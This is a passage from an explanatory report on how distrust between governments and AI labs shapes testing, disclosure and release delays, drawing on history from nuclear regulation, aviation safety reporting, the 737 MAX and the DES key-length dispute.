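# How relations between governments and AI labs affect the safety and release timing of advanced AI

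## The question, its terms and how an effect can be shown

A lab is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Labs and governments depend on each other. A lab needs legal permission to sell its models, and it often wants the government as a customer. A government wants to know what a new model can do before criminals or foreign states find out, and it can usually learn this only from the lab. In 2023 AI companies promised the White House that they would "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities, as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). A voluntary promise cannot force anyone to be frank, so much depends on whether the two sides believe each other.

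Suppose a lab has finished training a model that is clearly stronger than any on the market. The model gave worrying results on hacking tasks in the lab's own tests, and the lab's engineers think they have fixed the problem. An official in a government testing office, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), doubts that the model is safe. The lab must decide whether to share the bad results as well as the good ones, and the official must decide whether to explain the doubt, which might mean revealing secret intelligence or describing a test that the lab could then train its model to pass. If both hold back, the official has little evidence for judging the model, and the lab loses the chance for an outsider to find problems its engineers missed.

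Distrust between a government and a lab could lead the lab to test less, report less, release a model months late, or never release it. It is an open question whether distrust is the cause whenever one of these happens, and which of them does the most harm.

### Three kinds of distrust

Distrust is the expectation that the other side will mislead, misuse what it learns, or break its word. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They traced it to judgments of the other party's ability, integrity and benevolence. Their model describes two people in an organisation, so it fits a ministry and a company less well. Separating the three judgments is still useful, because doubt about each calls for a different remedy.

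Governments and labs can doubt each other's competence without suspecting bad faith. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two labs described models that the companies have struggled to make safe enough for the public. An official who believes everything a lab says may still doubt its ability to control such a model. Labs also have reasons to doubt officials. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) lists scarce technical talent among the causes of the US government's slow uptake of AI. It is about agencies that use AI rather than agencies that test it, but both need the same scarce people. An office that cannot interpret a test result, or cannot keep it secret, will unintentionally misuse what it learns. Hiring and better security help prevent this.

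They do not address doubts about the labs' honesty. In September 2026, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said of the labs, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models" (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026). Chan's complaint was that the tests labs publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model. This is not an accusation of lying, because a report can describe the tested version accurately and still give a false impression of the version in use. The remedy is verification, which means checking a claim against evidence that does not depend on the claimant's word.

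People may also fear that the other side will use shared information against them. Mayer and colleagues suggested that an employee might not admit mistakes to a manager who is able and honest but has no particular attachment to that employee, because the manager may use the admission for the company's good at the employee's expense. A lab facing a capable and truthful regulator is in much the same position. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) listed what a lab risks by describing the models it runs internally. Competitors may learn its research strategy, attackers may learn where its defences are weak, and regulators may dislike how little human supervision the models get. They also noted that pressure to publish may discourage a lab from examining its own practices closely, since it cannot be made to reveal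 a flaw it never found. Economists have built formal models of this choice.

Charnock and colleagues think that labs can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or auditors in confidence. They concede that confidentiality cannot stop a regulator from finding a lab's practices inadequate, and for some labs that will be the main fear. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that information-sharing schemes handle disclosures predictably and give participants confidence that taking part will not bring disproportionate legal, reputational or competitive risk. The second recommendation matters more because, as Mayer and colleagues observed, a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is entirely predictable but hears none.

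A government is also made up of many offices, which may trust the same lab to different degrees. On 2 September 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the government and Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, were "in tune together". The next day Emil Michael, who leads research and engineering at the Pentagon, posted that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk, a label that lets the government bar its contractors from using a company's products. Both statements appear in FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Offices within a single department can differ too. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, and according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) it was using Anthropic's strongest model in April while the department's leaders insisted that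 the company was a risk. The claim that "the government" distrusts Anthropic is therefore too vague to be of much use unless it names the office. There are also divisions within labs. Employees told Mills they fear that executives will choose profits over safety, so an official might reasonably believe a lab's safety staff and doubt its management.

### Three outcomes, and the problem of internal use

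Weaker safety practice means that a developer does less testing or reporting, or provides less protection, than it otherwise would have. Delayed deployment means that the developer releases a capability later than it would otherwise have chosen to. Non-deployment means that a capability exists but some group of users has no access to it, and nobody has set a release date.

The outcome can differ between groups of users. In a staged release, a lab gives a model to a few chosen users first and to the public later. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 this way, with officials approving access customer by customer, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). Little changes for approved customers, while everyone else faces a delay, or non-deployment if no release date follows.

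Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the lab that built it, before or without public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explained why such use can be riskier than a public product built from the same model. Labs often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, launch training runs and direct other models, which a public chatbot cannot do. Outsiders can learn about a public product from user complaints, press coverage and independent research, but they learn about an internal model only what the lab chooses to disclose.

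Rules have been slow to cover the internal use of AI systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reported that experts already saw internal deployment as a possible legal loophole. Among the laws and bills that Kwon and Casper compared, a proposed US federal act would apply its penalties only after a developer released a system externally. California's and New York's laws mention internal use, but their duties depend on whether a lab uses a model "extensively", which neither law defines.

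A lab may still use a model internally when the public has no access to it. Mills reported that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to stop releasing future frontier models publicly and deploy them only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Chan said that models inside labs often run without the usual safeguards against misuse and harm. A government that blocks a release without inspecting what happens inside the lab changes who uses the model, and may leave it with the users whom outsiders can observe least. Such inspection is possible. Charnock and colleagues noted that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the independent evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. But METR got that access because the labs agreed to it.

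### When a delay is worth its cost

Whether a delay does more good than harm comes down to a subtraction:

net value of delay = H − (b × n) − R

H is the expected harm that the delay avoids, b is the benefit lost per week, n is the number of weeks, and R is any harm from rivals who release their own models during the delay. H equals the fall in the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage the disaster would do.

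The numbers in this example are invented. A lab could release a model today with a 2% chance of an incident costing $20 billion. Eight weeks of testing and repair would cut the chance to 0.5%, so H is 1.5% of $20 billion, or $300 million. Users and the lab together would lose $25 million of benefit a week, or $200 million over the eight weeks. A rival with weaker safeguards would pick up some of the waiting customers, adding $40 million of expected harm. Subtracting both amounts from H gives the delay a net benefit of $60 million. The table changes one input at a time.

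| Input changed | Net value of the delay |
|---|---|
| None | +$60 million |
| Delay lasts 11 weeks instead of 8 | −$15 million |
| Weekly benefit is $35 million instead of $25 million | −$20 million |
| Rivals add $120 million of harm instead of $40 million | −$20 million |
| Testing cuts the risk to 1% instead of 0.5% | −$40 million |
| The incident would cost $2 trillion instead of $20 billion | about +$29.8 billion |

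The answer is most sensitive to H. The gain would disappear if rival harm rose by 150%, if the delay grew by 30%, or if H fell by only a fifth. H would fall that far if testing lowered the risk by less than 1.2 percentage points instead of the assumed 1.5, and nobody can measure the risk of a new model that precisely. Distrust also affects estimates of H, so an official and a lab can both do the arithmetic correctly and still reach opposite conclusions. An official who doubts the lab's results will start from a risk well above 2%, while a lab that thinks the official's testers are incompetent will expect them to find almost nothing in eight weeks.

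The last row helps explain why people who agree on everything else disagree about delay. If a model could do trillions of dollars of damage, waiting for years looks worthwhile. But one lab's delay is worth much less if its rivals carry on, because a rival's comparable model might then threaten the same damage, and R would not stay at $40 million.

Distrust can also lengthen a delay without making it more useful. Suppose the testing needs only five weeks, and arguments about who may see what take up the other three. Those three weeks avoid no harm, and the $75 million they cost is due to distrust. The five weeks of testing would have been worthwhile anyway.

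Weaker safety practice raises the probability of an incident, which is easy to miss because no launch date moves and no customer complains. If a lab tests less and the chance of the incident rises from 2% to 3%, the expected loss rises by $200 million, as much as the benefit lost in the entire eight-week delay. If the lab does not deploy the model at all, the benefit lost grows every week, while the harm avoided cannot exceed $400 million in this example, even if the risk disappears entirely. If half of the harm in the original example would begin inside the lab, where staff keep using the model throughout the delay, H falls to $150 million and the delay causes a net loss of $90 million.

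The formula is crude. It treats each week's benefit as permanently lost, which is roughly right if a successor will soon replace the model but overstates the loss if the model will be used for a long time. It also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The lab bears much of the loss from waiting, while the victims of an incident may never have used its products.

### What would show that distrust was the cause

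Calling a release late means comparing it with the date the lab would have chosen if it and the government had trusted each other. Nobody can observe that date, so any effect of distrust has to be inferred from other evidence. Messages written at the time may record the reason for a decision before anyone had cause to make it sound better. The order of events can rule out an explanation, because a quarrel can't have caused a lab to postpone a launch if the postponement came first. The best evidence is a comparison in which little differs except trust, such as when a lab offers the same model to two agencies but trusts only one.

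Other causes can produce the same outcomes. Commercial pressure can lead a lab to skimp on tests even under a friendly regulator. It usually discourages delay, because a lab that waits may lose customers and its technical lead to rivals that do not, as an Inc. Russia article pointed out in November 2026. The same article reported that OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model while developers brought it up to the company's own safety standards, a delay that can be explained without government involvement.

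Real technical risk of that sort is the hardest rival cause to separate from distrust, because it also creates distrust. A dangerous model both alarms officials and slows down engineers, so someone who sees the alarm and then the delay may wrongly conclude that the alarm caused the delay.

A shortage of computing power is easier to overlook. A lab without enough chips to serve a large model to millions of people may offer it to a few customers and say it is being cautious. If the lab widens access when new data centres open rather than when new test results come in, the shortage is the better explanation.

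Ordinary law also causes delays. Vaintrob's list of reasons why US agencies adopt AI slowly includes convoluted procurement, outdated computer systems and burdensome legal requirements, all of which would delay even a supplier everyone trusted. Legal delays are harder to separate from distrust when legislators passed the law because they did not believe what companies told them, since the law can then cause delays years after the distrust that led to it.

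An episode from September 2026 shows how easily an observer can pick the wrong cause. UK AISI has typically carried out pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its public release. That month Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models that, according to press reports, the institute would not get to test. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies to wait until US authorities had tested the models. If that is right, the institute lost its access because of a request from Washington, but an observer in London who did not know about the request could have concluded that the labs had lost faith in British testers.

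A government's stated reasons for acting need to be checked against its conduct. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, had to decide whether the US government sincerely regarded Anthropic as a security risk. FedScoop reported that she cited the government's own use of Anthropic's Mythos model as a reason to think it did not, and found that officials had retaliated against the company for speaking out in public. A month later a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges accepted that Anthropic could in theory alter the software it supplied, and treated this as evidence of a genuine risk. Both rulings can stand because the courts applied different statutes. But even after far more scrutiny than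 most such disputes get, they leave two accounts of why the government acted.

A lab and an agency can work well together without trusting each other. Mayer and colleagues pointed out that people cooperate with those they distrust when a third party will punish deceit, when little is at stake, or when the other side's interests match their own. For example, a lab may promptly report every incident to an agency it distrusts because the fine for not reporting is large. A researcher would therefore need to know the size of the fine before counting the lab's reporting record as evidence of trust.

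## Nuclear power and aviation, 1946–2020

Investigations of reactor accidents and air crashes provide good evidence of how regulators and companies treated each other, because investigators read memos and question staff. Some companies hid defects from a regulator because they feared its response. In the early decades of nuclear power, officials did much of the hiding themselves because they wanted the industry to succeed.

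### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began in 1946 as a government monopoly on nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress told it to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from that industry's hazards, while it went on making weapons. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judged that one agency could not do all of this well. They were historians at the AEC's successor, which has some interest in that conclusion, but the episodes they recount support it.

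In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts said it did not have enough information to say the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The law required the AEC to keep a congressional committee fully informed, but the committee learned of the panel's doubts only because one commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed them. The AEC then offered Congress the panel's report on condition that it stay confidential, and refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. In August the commissioners voted three to one to grant a conditional permit. Harold Vance, who voted for it, said that waiting for proper assurance "might delay a very important program".

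Part of the reactor's core melted in 1966 when a loose metal plate blocked the coolant, although no dangerous amount of radiation escaped. The builders had added the plate late as a safety measure, so the accident does not prove that the panel's particular worries were right. Congress had already responded to the secrecy in 1957 by requiring the AEC to publish the panel's reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor application. Congressional staff also considered moving regulation to a separate agency but advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit enough qualified people.

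The AEC hid bad news from Congress again in 1971. Researchers in Idaho had drained the cooling water from a model reactor core nine inches long to see whether the emergency supply would reach it. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break that had drained the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the test was far from proving that real cooling systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the result from the public and the congressional committee while it wrote interim rules, because it feared that a debate would slow licensing and reduce support for its breeder programme. When the news came out, critics demanded a halt to licensing. The AEC held 135 days of hearings over a year and a half, which led to small but important changes in the rules.

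The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970, while the AEC's caseload grew by about 600% and its regulatory staff by about 50%. Distrust was not the main reason for the slowdown at first, since it began before anyone outside the AEC had heard of the Idaho tests.

Distrust better explains what happened later at Shoreham, a finished plant on Long Island. New York officials did not believe people could escape a serious accident there, and they refused to take part in emergency planning. The federal regulator granted a licence for low-power operation, but the owner eventually agreed with the state never to run the plant, which for an AI model would be called non-deployment. Massachusetts also refused to take part in emergency planning for Seabrook, in New Hampshire, which took 17 years to get from application to operating licence. Yankee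 Rowe, a plant less than a sixth of Seabrook's size, had taken four years in the 1950s. Size and complexity must account for some of the difference.

On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). Critics of nuclear power had long wanted the split so that regulation would be stricter. President Nixon had asked for it after the 1973 oil embargo because he hoped a separate agency would license plants faster.

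### Chernobyl and the secrets of the RBMK

Until 1984, the Soviet committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for designing the RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. A Soviet commission described what followed in a 1991 report. The International Atomic Energy Agency reprinted the report, along with its own advisers' conclusions, in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

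One of the RBMK's two most important faults was that the reaction tended to speed up when the cooling water boiled, which engineers call a positive void coefficient. A reactor runs because neutrons from one splitting atom go on to split others. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting atoms, while the cooling water absorbs some of them. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so boiling leaves more neutrons to split atoms, and the extra heat produces more steam. Other effects outweighed this one in normal operation, but not at very low power with most of the control rods out.

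The other problem was the control rods, which operators lower into the core to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. On an RBMK, a length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod, and when the rod was fully raised there were 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, and the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part arrived. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in. Later research found that if the core contained the equivalent of only seven rods, an emergency shutdown would strengthen the reaction for the first eight seconds.

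An accident at the first RBMK reactor, near Leningrad, released radioactivity on 30 November 1975 and gave Soviet engineers an early warning about the design. The official explanation was that a badly made fuel channel had failed, but the ministry's own experts understood that the design was to blame. In 1976 the institute in charge of the reactor's science called for a faster shutdown system. Nobody installed one until after Chernobyl, and the operators of the other RBMK plants were not told what had really caused the accident.

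Anatoly Dyatlov, a deputy chief engineer at Chernobyl, explained in Nuclear Engineering International that operators did get a new rule after the Leningrad accident. They needed the chief engineer's permission to run a reactor with fewer than the equivalent of 26 control rods in the core, and had to shut it down below 15. They thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly spread across the core, and did not know that the emergency shutdown might fail below the limit. Dyatlov had a motive to blame the designers, since he went to prison for the Chernobyl accident, but the IAEA's advisers agreed with him about what the operators had understood.

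In late 1983 engineers starting up new reactors, one of them at Chernobyl, measured the effect of the faulty rods. The chief designer's organisation told every RBMK plant that it intended to limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but it never imposed the limit or explained the danger to the operators. Secrecy was only part of the failure, because the plants had received a warning and nobody followed it up. Many specialists apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

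On 26 April 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's fourth reactor was running a test of its electricity supply. Power had dropped far below the planned level, and the crew had withdrawn almost all the rods to keep the reactor going. They probably did not know how few were effectively left in the core, because the instruments that calculated this were about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes each time. When an operator pressed the emergency button, the rods began to descend and the power surged. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods were probably a decisive factor, though they could not be certain what began the surge.

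The crew made serious mistakes of their own. They broke the 15-rod rule, and when the test stopped going to plan, they changed the plan on the spot. The Soviet commission thought the crew might have acted differently if they had known what the rule was for. This seems likely, since people are more willing to break a rule about efficiency than one that keeps the emergency shutdown working.

Foreign experts did not learn the full story for years either. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* recorded Soviet officials' admission in August 1986 that the steam effect had made the accident worse. The officials did not mention the rods, and they put most of the blame on the operators. The IAEA's advisers found this account plausible and did not publish a correction until 1992. Yet the designers had announced their main repairs less than a month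 and a half after the explosion, including a rule to keep nearly all the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. They could hardly have moved so fast without already knowing what was wrong.

The designers and their supervisors belonged to the same ministry, and neither gained by exposing the other's mistakes. The operators, who belonged to a different ministry, bore the consequences. The friendly relationship between developer and regulator weakened safety practice for more than ten years.

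### What changed after Three Mile Island

After the American split of 1974, safety information still did not always reach the people who needed it. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and sharply reduced the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held and very little radioactivity got out. Eighteen months earlier a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made a similar mistake, but the reactor was at low power and survived. Nobody had covered up the incident. Walker and Wellock write that other plants had suffered similar malfunctions, but no one had pulled the information together and passed it on.

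The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Every couple of years, INPO sends about 20 people, some from its own staff and others from rival utilities, to a plant for roughly two weeks. They watch the operators at work, look for weaknesses and grade the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but its president announces them to the industry's chief executives at a private yearly meeting, so executives hear about their plants' bad grades in front of their peers.

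Utilities face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and charges more for plants with poor grades. Since 1975, federal law has also made every reactor owner liable for a share of the damages if an accident at another owner's plant exceeds that plant's insurance. The utilities that employ the visiting inspectors would therefore share the cost of a large accident caused by a problem the inspectors missed.

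Even so, a company could ignore INPO for a long time. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a letter condemning its management, and the top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's authority depended on the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

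INPO also gave the NRC some of its reports on safety incidents, on condition that the NRC did not publish them. An anti-nuclear group sued for their release. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled that the government could withhold commercial information that a company had supplied voluntarily and did not normally make public. The ruling allowed INPO to keep sharing reports in confidence, but left the public unable to judge them. The NRC and INPO still work together closely, and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention* (2026), which the nuclear safety treaty requires the country to submit.

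The NRC also stations its own inspectors at the plants. It had tried a limited resident inspector program before the accident and, according to the NRC, made it permanent at all commercial plants afterwards. Walker and Wellock report at least two inspectors per site. The owner must give them an office and immediate access to the plant, and employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC moves inspectors after seven years at most so that they don't grow too attached to the people they inspect. Placing evaluators inside AI labs follows the same idea.

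Plants became much more reliable under this system. James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant had gone from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from INPO or the resident inspectors. The NRC tightened operator training and many other rules at the same time, and a utility makes more money when its reactor keeps running. Researchers in other industries have assigned inspectors at random to some sites and not others, but nobody did this with nuclear plants.

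The system has also failed badly. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors had been on site throughout. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general found that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced this decision, and the owner later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the lid's condition. The NRC is also not fully protected from political pressure. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, which no president had done before, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*.

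Inspection also has drawbacks, and the industry complained about them. In a 1994 report for a nuclear trade group, consultants called the NRC's methods a "serious threat to America's nuclear energy resource", partly because, they said, those methods distracted managers from the most important hazards. The trade group had an interest in lighter regulation, but the NRC itself accepted that some of its rules cost more than their safety benefits justified, and it began to concentrate on the larger risks.

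### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

The Davis-Besse valve case had a parallel in aviation. In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. On 1 December a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

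The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975 and promised not to punish those who used it. Few pilots did, because the FAA could also take away their licences. It therefore asked NASA, which knew about aircraft but had no power over pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, with the FAA paying for it, and works like this:

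1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker writes to NASA about a mistake or hazard, with a name and contact details on a separate strip of the form.
2. At least two specialists read the report. They send accounts of crimes to the Justice Department and accounts of accidents to the accident investigators, and neither kind gets any protection.
3. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can deal with it, without naming the person who wrote in. The specialists may telephone that person first for more detail.
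4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back as a receipt. It removes identifying details from the rest and adds selected reports to a public database.
5. If the FAA finds out about the mistake in some other way, the pilot can produce the receipt. The FAA may still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension.

The last step applies only if the mistake was unintentional, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Mistakes caused by incompetence do not qualify. A pilot who distrusts the FAA can still use the system, because it requires confidence only in NASA and in a published rule.

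NASA had received well over a million reports by 2020 and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The reports help identify hazards but don't reliably show how common they are, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. Removing names protects pilots because there are so many of them. It does little for a company with few competitors, since anyone who reads about a defect in a new airliner or frontier model can usually guess who made it.

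### The fall in fatal accidents after 1998

In the late 1990s the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pool what they knew. It studied past accidents, chose the measures that seemed likely to save the most lives, and asked its members to adopt them voluntarily. Airlines also began to routinely analyse flight-recorder data and run their own reporting schemes, under which the FAA agreed to treat honest mistakes leniently. The team claims that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

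The fall was real and large, but data sharing explains only part of it. The national system that pools airlines' flight data and reports began in 2007, near the end of the period, so it cannot have caused most of the improvement. Another likely cause is a cockpit device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The FAA made it compulsory for airliners by 2005, after several such crashes. The safety team also promoted the device, so the team's contribution is hard to separate from the regulator's. Fatal crashes are also so rare that the percentage fall depends heavily on which years are compared. Data sharing probably helped the industry choose the right measures and adopt them sooner, but nobody has reliably measured this effect.

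### The Boeing 737 MAX

By this time the FAA relied on manufacturers for much of its own work. It had long allowed selected company employees to check designs on its behalf, because it could never hire enough engineers to check everything. From 2009 Boeing managed these employees itself. According to a House transportation committee investigation published in September 2020, about 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

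The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the tailplane to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. Boeing originally meant it for rare high-speed manoeuvres and limited each tailplane movement to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but did not make this clear to all the FAA staff who needed to know. They included the group that decided how much training pilots would need. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group about the change. As a result, the manuals and training for airline pilots left MCAS out.

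The House committee also found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about a 2012 simulator test. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software misfired, and judged that the outcome would have been catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety case that pilots would react within about four seconds.

Much of this silence had a financial motive. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX, and fuller disclosure of MCAS might have led the FAA to require that training. Boeing's staff did fear what the FAA would do with the facts, but they feared that it would decide correctly, and better relations would not have removed that motive. Boeing also failed to share information internally. A jury acquitted one of the two technical pilots in 2022, after his lawyers argued that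 the company's engineers had not told him about the change.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators also found errors in maintenance and in the crew's response. In the weeks after the crash, some American pilots complained about the MAX to NASA's reporting system, and one captain called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Boeing had left the MCAS software out of the manual, so no pilot could have reported its danger before the crash.

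In December 2018 the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a repair, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for a similar reason and killed 157 people, bringing the total death toll to 346.

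China grounded the aircraft the next day, before any other country. The FAA followed on 13 March, after most of the world's regulators.

| Regulator | Approved the repaired aircraft | Time since the country or bloc grounded it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 November 2020 | 20 months |
| European Union | 27 January 2021 | 22 months |
| China | 2 December 2021 | nearly 33 months |

European officials no longer relied on the FAA's judgment and did their own review, which added ten weeks. That is a fair estimate of the delay caused by lost trust when the second regulator wanted an answer quickly. China took ten months longer than Europe to accept much the same repair to the 737 MAX. Its officials made their own demands about the design and pilot training, but China was also in a trade dispute with the United States, was developing a competitor to the 737, and had little need for extra aircraft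 during the pandemic. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023, 13 months after their regulator had accepted the repair, so doubts about the design cannot explain that final delay.

Delegation did not have to end this way. INPO also relies on industry employees as inspectors, but they inspect other companies' plants, and their employers lose money if they miss something. The Boeing employees who checked the MAX for the FAA depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA had no equivalent of a resident inspector who could have seen the change to MCAS firsthand, so when Boeing's staff did not mention it, the agency had little chance of finding out. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS and gave the FAA the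 power to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf.

Those changes make a regulator more likely to learn about safety problems, but they cannot force it to act. The NRC at Davis-Besse and the FAA after the Lion Air crash both had enough evidence to stop operations but chose to wait.

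## Cryptography and satellite imagery, 1975–2020

American security agencies worried that encryption and satellite pictures would work well for foreign governments, criminals and terrorists, whereas regulators of reactors and airliners worry that a product will fail. The agencies could rarely explain their fears in detail without revealing secrets, and companies and researchers often did not accept them on trust.

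### The 56-bit key

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and also protects American ones. The two jobs conflicted in the 1970s, when the National Bureau of Standards, the Commerce Department agency now called NIST, wanted an encryption method for unclassified government data. IBM offered a cipher developed from its work on cash machines, and in 1977 the cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

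A cipher scrambles a message with a key, which is a string of binary digits, or bits. If the cipher has no flaw, an attacker must try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the work. NSA's declassified internal history of the period shows that NSA officials disagreed about whether to help with DES. A good standard might spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists whose messages NSA wanted to read. But NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting telephone calls of US officials and defence companies on a large scale, and it decided that protecting American communications mattered more. To limit the damage to its own ability to read messages, NSA helped IBM strengthen the cipher against every attack except trying all the keys, and pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, before they compromised on 56.

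The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) that NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had not tampered with the design. This published summary left out NSA's request for a 48-bit key.

Academic critics, including Martin Hellman of Stanford, suspected that NSA had also hidden a trapdoor in the cipher. IBM could not reassure them, because NSA had asked it not to discuss some of the agency's test results. The critics were right about the key but apparently wrong about the trapdoor. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that some of NSA's changes seem to have protected DES against a form of attack that few people then knew about.

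At a 1976 workshop, most participants estimated that a machine costing $10 million to $12 million could try every key in six months to ten years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. At the same speed, finding a 48-bit key would have taken about 13 minutes and a 64-bit key about 20 months.

NSA's pressure led to weaker safety practice, since IBM would probably have used a longer key without it. NSA wanted a shorter key because it worried about who else might use the product, not because it distrusted IBM. It gave the company's project leader, Walter Tuchman, a security clearance and worked closely with him.

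The harm to users was small at first. Most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted thought DES adequate for at least five to ten years. The harm grew because DES remained a standard until the early 2000s. A former NSA evaluator explained in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that nobody had provided for lengthening the key, because the evaluators did not expect people to rely on DES for so long. NSA proposed a more sophisticated algorithm in 1987, but banks had spent heavily on DES and asked to keep it.

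### Reviewing research before publication

According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), NSA also worried that academic papers might help foreign governments adopt ciphers the agency could not break, or alert them to weaknesses in the ones they had. It feared that publication might also endanger American codes, some of which stay in use for decades.

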